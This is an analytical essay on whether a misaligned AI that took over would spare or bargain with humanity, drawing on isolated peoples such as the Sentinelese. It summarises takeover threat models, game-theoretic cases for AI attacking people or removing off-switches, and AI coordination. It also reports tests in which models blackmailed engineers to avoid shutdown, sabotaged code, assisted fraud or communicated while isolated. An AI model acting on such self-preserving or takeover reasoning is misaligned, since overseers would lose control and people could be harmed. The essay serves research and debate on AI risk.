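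That November an American missionary, John Allen Chau, paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. Indian police arrested the people who had helped him but never tried to arrest any Sentinelese. When police approached by boat to look for the body, they saw armed men on the beach and withdrew. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, and police arrested him too. In both cases India used its power against intruders or their helpers.

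Goodwill is the best explanation for this, though concern for India's reputation may also contribute, since an attack on the islanders would cause an outcry. But India also gives up very little by leaving them alone. The island has no natural harbour and no known minerals, and the history of its neighbours suggests that this matters.

### Neighbours whose land was wanted

In 1858 the British founded a penal colony at Port Blair, on the land of the Great Andamanese. The Great Andamanese population fell from perhaps 3,500 in the 1790s to 625 in 1901 and 19 in 1961. The colonists fought them and took their land, but disease probably killed many more than the fighting did. The Cari, one of their ten tribes, went from 39 people in 1901 to 9 in 1931. In 2020 there were 59 Great Andamanese, most of whom spoke Hindi.

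Some British officials meant well but misjudged what would help the islanders. They set up "Andaman Homes" to feed and civilise them, and crowding there helped spread deadly disease. India's coconut expeditions to North Sentinel were also well meant and could have done similar harm.

The Jarawa, on the main Andaman islands, kept outsiders away by force until the late 1990s. When India built a trunk road through their forest in the 1970s and 1980s, they attacked the workers. Measles broke out among them after they began to come out of the forest peacefully, and tour operators drove visitors along the road to look at them. India's Supreme Court ordered parts of the road closed in 2002, but the local administration kept them open. Even so, recent censuses show the Jarawa population growing, unlike that of the Great Andamanese, which fell because of the penal colony.

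The Shompen are hunter-gatherers in the interior of Great Nicobar, south of North Sentinel Island. The 2011 census counted 229 of them. Their island lies close to the shipping route through the Strait of Malacca, and the Indian government wants to build a container port, an airport, a power plant and a township there. Mongabay-India's *Green tribunal rules in favour of Great Nicobar Island project* (2026) puts the cost at 810 billion rupees. The builders would clear 130.75 square kilometres of forest and perhaps a million trees, according to The Wire's *NGT Greenlights Infra Projects on Great Nicobar, Cites National Importance* (2026). The Federal's *NGT clears mega infra project in Great Nicobar Island* (2026) describes the forest as home to the Shompen and the Nicobarese, the island's other indigenous people.

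On 16 February 2026 the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, refused to interfere with the project's clearance, citing its safeguards and strategic importance. A critic quoted by The Wire pointed out that a case was still before the Calcutta High Court. In May the government's press office, PIB, said that nobody proposed to displace the Shompen or the Nicobarese, and that the tribal reserve would grow overall.

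PIB also gave the forest loss as 1.82 per cent. That figure fits the forests of the whole Andaman and Nicobar archipelago, but the project would clear about a seventh of Great Nicobar itself. A promise not to move the Shompen offers limited reassurance, because the Great Andamanese lost most of their people long before anyone put the survivors on a reservation, and the port would bring a large population of newcomers to an island of about 8,000 people.

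The forest to be cleared is about 1/25,000 of India's land, and North Sentinel is about 1/55,000. India could easily do without either, but only the forest is beside a major shipping lane. Even a place that makes up a small share of a rich country's territory may not be safe, because the country may want that particular place.

### Loggers and miners in the Amazon

Many isolated peoples in the Amazon live on land that outsiders already want. In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted peoples in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. It found that loggers threatened nearly two-thirds of the 196 and miners about 40 per cent. In Peru, the government sold logging concessions on land used by the Mashco Piro, who killed loggers with arrows in 2024.

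Governments sometimes protect such people even when the land is valuable. In the Brazilian state of Rondônia, ranchers and illegal miners killed all but one man of a small people whose name nobody recorded. To protect him, Brazil then barred outsiders from about 80 square kilometres of land surrounded by cattle ranches. He lived there alone until he died in 2022.

Goodwill can outweigh some economic value. A government willing to give up as much as 5 units of value to avoid harming a people will leave them land worth 1 or 4 units to others, but not land worth 50. It must also control those who would profit from taking the land, which the British government failed to do in Tasmania. Brazil's rules also failed to protect the people of the last man in Rondônia, though they later protected him.

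### What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

If goodwill protects people only when the sacrifice is small enough, then how much an AI would have to give up matters. Yudkowsky accepts that the sacrifice could be tiny but doubts that an AI would make it without caring about people. He gives the example of Bernard Arnault, whose wealth doesn't mean he would give someone $77.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give to charity, about $100 million by one estimate. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses. If he spent $77 on each of a series of random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible things to pay for than that. But humanity would not be a random cause to an AI, because humans would have built it, trained it on their writing and been the first to interact with it.

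Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore thinks the debate should be about whether an AI would care even slightly about humans. He argued this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) by Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, perhaps by about a month, because it would have to avoid the fastest possible industrial growth, which would wreck the climate. If it expected to use its resources over ten billion years, a month would be one part in 120 billion.

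A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that protecting wild places, and even respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. North Sentinel fits Christiano's argument, since India reserves the island, 18 millionths of its land, for perhaps a hundred people. But India had no other plans for the island, so it gave up less than the area suggests.

The amounts in the table are based on the assumption that an AI collects all the Sun's light, and on Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts for a human body.

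| Share of the Sun's output | Power in billions of watts | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 170,000,000 | all the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 10⁻¹² (a trillionth) | 380,000 | the energy of everyone's body, 480 times over |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 800 | the energy of everyone's body |

An AI could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up a billionth of its resources. A trillionth would be too little for that but enough to keep people alive in shelters. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, and that keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth.

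Soares also expects an indifferent AI to kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, a researcher who agrees with almost all of Christiano's comment, replied that the AI could prevent this by assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person, which would not take much energy compared with what the people themselves use. This seems right once an AI is fully in control, but it is less convincing while the AI is still weak. Christiano himself thinks that an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions.

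### When slight concern would not be enough

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, or have some outside incentive to do so. He also gives a 20 per cent chance that this would not be enough to save them from its industrial growth, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that it would exist and be enough. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. It might also never get round to such a minor goal, just as people and organisations seldom get round to theirs. And if several AIs were racing for Earth's resources, any that delayed might fall behind.

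Greenblatt makes clear that these are guesses, and one reader of his post put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Counting other causes of death, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would carry a 25 per cent risk of human extinction. Levin (2026), in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

An AI might also care about humans in the wrong way. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), a discussion on LessWrong, reprints an exchange on this between Christiano and Soares. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared a little about humans could likewise prefer to change them into something it liked better. Or it might grant their wishes, and most people might not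 be wise enough to wish for things that left them alive and well.

Christiano answers that ordinary people don't try to be kind in this way, and that they try something else if the people they are helping hate the help. India's treatment of the Sentinelese is a fair example, since it brought gifts for years, was often met with arrows, and eventually stopped. The Andaman Homes are an example that supports Soares. Soares moved somewhat towards Christiano's view during the exchange, and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people and alter them.

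Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubts that an AI's slight concern for humans would last. He thinks an AI might begin with something like human kindness and later find the idea confused, much as people who stopped believing in sky gods stopped making sacrifices to them without feeling that they had become cruel. Greenblatt finds the comparison with humans implausible, because he expects most people would still want to preserve others who wished to go on living, however long they reflected.

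Another contributor points out that people spend money on animal welfare but much more on meat, eggs and cheese. People who care a little about the weak may still harm them to get something they want more. Christiano's own example of human kindness is kindness to cows, which people kill whenever it serves another purpose. His argument therefore depends on an AI having almost nothing to gain from harming people, and no strong preference about what to do with them or with Earth.

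### Where an AI's concern might come from

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they show some kindness to weaker creatures. Yudkowsky attributes this to a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, for example, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that the details of niceness would differ in a very different mind, and that people would probably not recognise the result as niceness.

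Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list of accidents. If ten separate things made humans kinder, kindness is probably not a rare fluke, and other minds may have their own sources of it. Developers train AI to imitate people, many of them kind, and reward it for treating users well. But he is persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument that evolution shaped human kindness while humans were not very clever, whereas AI training continues as the system gets smarter. If kindness keeps getting in the way, it will eventually disappear.

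Developers can also try to teach concern deliberately. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to do so at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional tests, earlier models had sometimes sabotaged research or blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

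The most efficient training used conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. It cut misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, using one 28th as much text as the direct method needed to do the same. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Claude should follow reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

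Lessons learned in one setting can therefore carry over to another, but don't always. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

It is also unclear how long the gains last. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains survived the later training they tried. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which had AI agents develop alignment training, did not test whether improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is where Christiano would expect kindness to wear away. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented cases of leading models from several companies sabotaging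 code and assisting fraud.

These failures do not refute Christiano, because a model that sometimes helps with fraud might still slightly prefer that people survive. The successes don't prove him right either, because a model could behave well in certain tests without caring about anyone.

Such tests also can't put a model in the position that matters most, where it could take all of humanity's land and energy and keep them. No AI has yet had that chance. Yudkowsky imagines a clever, easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to run the universe, but who has never been offered it. India's restraint on North Sentinel is untested in much the same way, because nobody has yet found anything there worth taking.

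## Would a misaligned AI fight humanity or settle with it?

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, thinks a misaligned AI would probably settle with people rather than fight them. War wastes resources that both sides want, so rational parties that can communicate usually do better by making a deal. Barnett stresses that this reasoning doesn't require shared values. Economic models commonly treat strangers, firms and countries as indifferent to one another, yet they seldom predict war. When he asks people to imagine genetically enhanced humans, or human minds copied onto computers, becoming far more capable than everyone else, most expect such groups to trade with ordinary humans. He sees no reason to expect anything different from AI.

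He does not think a settlement is certain. If AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent.

Barnett argues that these models hold even when one side is much stronger. They do predict peace in that case, but people might not survive on the terms a much stronger AI would accept.

### What people could hold out for

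An AI that cared only about its own goals would never give people more than it would lose by removing them. It would lose the resources it used in the attack and whatever people destroyed before they were beaten, and neither amount depends on how much people need to live.

If everyone lived at Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, they would still fill roughly 5 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Growing their food takes far more land, and farming now uses 44 per cent of habitable land, according to Our World in Data. An AI that could spread disease or ruin harvests might be able to kill most people using fewer resources than it would gain from that land.

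Barnett has suggested that people might live well on a tiny share of an AI economy, such as 0.01 per cent. At today's level of output, that share would be worth a dollar or two per person per year. People would need something else to live on until the economy had grown 10,000-fold, when the share would equal all of today's output. That would take 13 years if output doubled every year, or 35 years if it grew by 30 per cent a year.

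Those early years are also when Earth's resources would matter most to an AI, because it would have no others and would need them to expand. Leaving land for crops, or limiting pollution so that people could breathe, would slow it down, but so would a war. If sparing people would delay it by a month, as Christiano guesses, an AI with no concern for them would settle only if a war would delay it longer. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories could delay it by years, but a sudden attack that left them standing might barely delay it, provided the AI no longer needed human workers.

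A settlement might also leave most people out. An AI would have the strongest reason to bargain with those who could do it the most damage, such as governments with nuclear weapons, and hardly any reason to offer anything to a weak country such as Burundi.

### Why a deal might fail

Barnett accepts that rational parties can end up fighting when they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises or can't divide what they are fighting over, but he sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that misjudgement and mistrust are especially likely between them.

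In Fearon's $100 example, a deal became impossible when both sides felt certain of winning, but a smaller disagreement can also prevent one. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them. The AI thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 from fighting. People think they have a 50 per cent chance, so they expect 0.5 × 80 = 40. Together they demand at least 112, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. If people put their chances at 30 per cent, they would demand only 24, bringing the total to 96, and a deal would be possible.

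Such disagreements are likely because nobody has ever fought a war of this kind. A score on a test of AI ability cannot be converted into a chance of victory, and some weapons that kill people would not harm machines. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, since many assume that AI will always be an obedient servant. An AI could try to correct them by showing what it could do, but a convincing demonstration might do serious damage or teach people how to defend themselves.

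AI's growing power creates a commitment problem. Suppose the world produces 100 units of output a year for eleven years, and a war would destroy a fifth of the output still to come. People have an even chance of winning a war this year, but only a 5 per cent chance from next year on.

| People's choice | What it is worth to them |
|---|---|
| Fight this year | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440 |
| Keep the peace and get everything this year | 100 + at most 240 = 340 |

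People can keep at most 240 of the later 1,000 because war would by then be worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 760 to the AI. An equal division of all eleven years would give each side 550, more than either could expect from war. But the AI would gain by breaking that agreement next year, so people do better by attacking now. If the AI foresees this, it may attack first.

Goldstein expects AI to keep becoming more powerful as developers use more data and computation, and as AI helps to improve AI. He cites a later paper by Fearon, who argued that rational rivals can often adjust their bargains to a gradual shift in power. Sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous because they leave rivals no time to adjust. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump. The motive to attack before a rival grows stronger does not always lead to war. The United States had that motive throughout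 its nuclear monopoly but held back.

Some compromises would themselves change how much power each side has. An AI becomes weaker in every later dispute if it accepts an off-switch, and stronger if people let it improve itself even a little. Neither side can safely make such concessions in exchange for a promise about the future.

Even if war broke out, the two sides might want to limit it. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a coastline, a border or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein calls these focal points and thinks humans and AI would have few in common. An AI may have no civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that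 fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and the enemy gets nothing. Each side would therefore hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish lists of the retaliation that each act of war would bring. For each human city, the list could name a group of AI computers that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. Like other threats to hardware, this would work only on an AI that could not easily replace the computers it lost.

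Goldstein's argument covers only AI of roughly human-level power, so it gives no reason to expect a vastly stronger AI to bargain with people. He writes that strategic models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". He regards human-level power as a wide middle range, but one reader of his introduction to the paper disputes this. If AI improves quickly, it might pass through that range before anyone has negotiated anything.

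### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose a way to make peace a better option than conflict. They begin with present law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company would profit from replacing an AI that shared 40 per cent of its goals with one that shared 80 per cent. But an AI that expected to be deleted or retrained would have a reason to resist, and people outside the company would bear most of the risk if it did.

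They treat humans and AI as two players in a game. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking includes a company shutting an AI down or changing its goals.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

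The result depends on an attack being decisive, with little loss to the attacker. If a one-sided attack yielded only 2,500, each side would do better to keep the peace as long as the other did. Barnett's optimism is consistent with payoffs like those. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider giving it rights, such as a right against harm similar to the laws that protect animals from cruelty. A company could still make the AI work for human purposes but could not delete it. In their example, an AI that obeys now gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from mutual war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving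 the AI alone, so there is peace. But the peace depends on people exploiting the AI. If they stopped, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

A small change in the numbers ends this peace. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, people who exploit the AI and an AI that obeys have only that much to divide between them. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so no version of the right can satisfy both.

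The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. People would lose whatever it gained, so they would always be tempted to take the right away.

### Trade instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would work better. Companies already have these rights. With them, an AI could trade a new vaccine for computing power and use that power for its own goals.

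A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would not work, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it. But courts can enforce small bargains. Without a contract, a buyer does best to take the goods without paying, and a seller does best to take the money without delivering. If each can sue the other, both do better by keeping the agreement, and in the article's example each gains 3 from every exchange.

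Each exchange earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but trade can continue indefinitely and an attack ends it. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than either could have gained by attacking.

Attacking can still be rational, because a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too. The table uses the article's payoffs for war to show how confident each side must be that the other will keep the peace.

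| What lasting trade is worth to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,500 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

This is why Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. People could still make AIs work for nothing then, so paying them would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a related proposal to give AIs many of the rights of human adults when they ask for autonomy, though it admits that the idea appears risky. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a post sharing Salib and Goldstein's article, Barnett (2024) wrote that the article matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

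### How far repeated trade protects people

The figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out discounting, which means valuing later income less than income now. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. With their numbers, trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. A chance that trade will soon end has the same effect as a discount, and an AI that expected robots to replace its human suppliers would expect trade with them to end soon.

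In their model, an attacker also loses everything it has earned so far. An AI that has gained 6,000 from 2,000 exchanges would have only 5,000 after a successful attack. A real AI would presumably keep its earlier gains and end up with 11,000, so past trade would give it no reason to hold back. It would compare the 5,000 from attacking with the value of future trade, and that comparison could change whenever it became stronger.

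The prize is also fixed at 5,000, while the gains from trade can grow for ever. But an AI that seized the world's land and power stations could go on using them every year. If trade brought it 3 a year and sole control would bring it 4, its total gains from trade would never match those from seizure, however long peace lasted. Repeated trade protects people only if the AI earns more each year by trading with them than it could by taking their resources and using them alone.

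Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. Like Smith, they argue that scarce computing power could keep people useful long after AI becomes better at every task. In their example, an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers if it is short of computer chips. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve, because they use energy too.

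They expect a more powerful AI to relieve such shortages, for instance by building fusion reactors. It might then run short only of chips, and people would still be useful. But it could build more chip factories, which would need land and energy. A shortage of chips therefore seems an unreliable basis for lasting peace.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment, researchers gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. Neither study involved a side that could easily replace the other's workers.

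Wealth can even attract attack when the law doesn't protect its owners. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition singled out wealthy Jewish merchants because it could take their property. They use it to argue that an AI that could make contracts would also need the right to sue anyone who harmed it. People who lived off their property alongside a stronger AI would need the same protection, which would depend on the AI still obeying the courts.

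### Whether AIs would own everything

If AIs can own property, work without rest and save most of what they earn, they may come to own nearly all property. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of the world's income and AIs with the rest. If people's income grows by 2 per cent a year and the AIs' income by 30 per cent, after twenty years people will be 49 per cent richer, but their share of the world's income will have fallen below 7 per cent.

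Salib does not find this alarming in itself. He compares people to South Koreans, who became rich partly by trading with much richer countries. A small share of a vast economy could still give everyone a high standard of living, as long as AIs do not bid up the price of land, food and energy faster than human incomes rise. The comparison is imperfect, because South Korea has an army and a powerful ally, and its customers could not copy its workers at will.

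Ownership also affects people's security. As AIs grow richer, human property becomes smaller relative to their wealth, which might make them less tempted to steal it. But people also become less able to defend themselves. Groups that own valuable land but produce little have often been in danger, as landlords were after communist revolutions. Esteban and colleagues' model suggests a similar danger.

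To slow the AIs' rise, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to their rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It would have to report what it used its computing power for, and it would have no general rights to privacy or to copy itself. They would base fines on how much a violation helped an AI become uncontrollable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. The AI would have a reason to obey because it would have something to lose.

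These rules would matter a great deal, because the proposal is meant for AI of moderate power. Weaker systems pose little threat with or without rights. If a system is strong enough to win with almost no losses, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Rights make things worse if they let a moderately powerful AI use its wealth to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because they expect that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack as soon as it could. That judgement assumes that humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If such an AI would have kept the peace without rights, giving it wealth might add more danger than it removed.

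### Whether either side could keep its promises

Contracts do not solve the commitment problem that comes with growing power. Small, frequent exchanges may build trust, but an AI's reliability while it still needs or fears people is weak evidence of how it would behave later.

Salib and Goldstein want people to grow stronger as well, so that an AI would always lose a lot by attacking. They suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. Like other threats of force, this one would work only if the AI could not disable the system first or rebuild quickly afterwards. Governments would also have to keep the system from going off by accident. If it worked, it could help hold an AI to a promise that no court could enforce.

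People would have trouble keeping their promises too. A new government could repeal the AIs' rights, and a company might break the rules to save money. Salib and Goldstein predict that people would override AI rights if an AI did something frightening, and they offer this as an answer to those who fear that early rights would be irreversible. But an AI that expects to become more frightening every year could conclude from the same prediction that it can't count on its rights for long.

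The dispute over off-switches raises the same difficulty. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs permanent ownership of the computing power they need and of their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. It argues that AIs would stay loyal partly because the same law would protect them from one another. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers the worry that such rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. It argues that they need not, because courts already weigh one person's rights against another's, and an AI could get a hearing before anyone switched it off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that an AI, unlike a person, can be offline for a while without lasting harm.

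A hearing might satisfy an AI that expected to win its case or to be switched back on unchanged. A misaligned AI would expect to lose, and its owner would probably want to retrain it. It would also have to accept staying switched off while its rivals kept growing. The law can make an off-switch fairer to such an AI and still give the AI no reason to leave the switch in place once it is strong enough to remove it.

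### One AI party or many

Both articles treat humans and AI as two sides that each make a single decision. A reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that neither side is likely to be so united, and Barnett also doubts that a war would be strictly between humans and AIs. Companies and governments already compete, and some might side with an AI that offered them an advantage.

Salib and Goldstein think there might be only one AI actor at first, even if it ran as millions of copies. Copies with the same goals have little to disagree about. In his own paper, Goldstein describes how AIs with different goals could gradually learn to act together. They might begin with strikes against the companies that used them, then pool money for shared projects, vote online and pay for their own police. The AIs that provided this policing might eventually tax the others and act much like a government. He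 adds that AIs could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do, and that a country with weak institutions would be the easiest place to start.

In Schelling's example of how much coordination matters, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if nobody wants to go first. A group of AIs planning an attack might have the same trouble coordinating, and any of them could give the plan away. If 100 AIs of different designs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of warning people, there would be only a 0.6 per cent chance that none of them did. If all 100 were copies that reasoned alike, that chance could be as high as 95 per cent, because they would probably all make the same choice.

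Goldstein therefore suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to act together. The AIs would also have to be unable to work out a plan among themselves, which is hard to guarantee. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. This does not show that they shared a lasting goal or would have joined a war against people.

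Disagreement among AIs would help people most if some of the AIs wanted to warn or defend humans. Rival AIs might instead fight one another over land and power stations, and that war could kill people even if no AI chose to attack them. The AIs might also agree to divide what people owned among themselves, much as European empires divided Africa.
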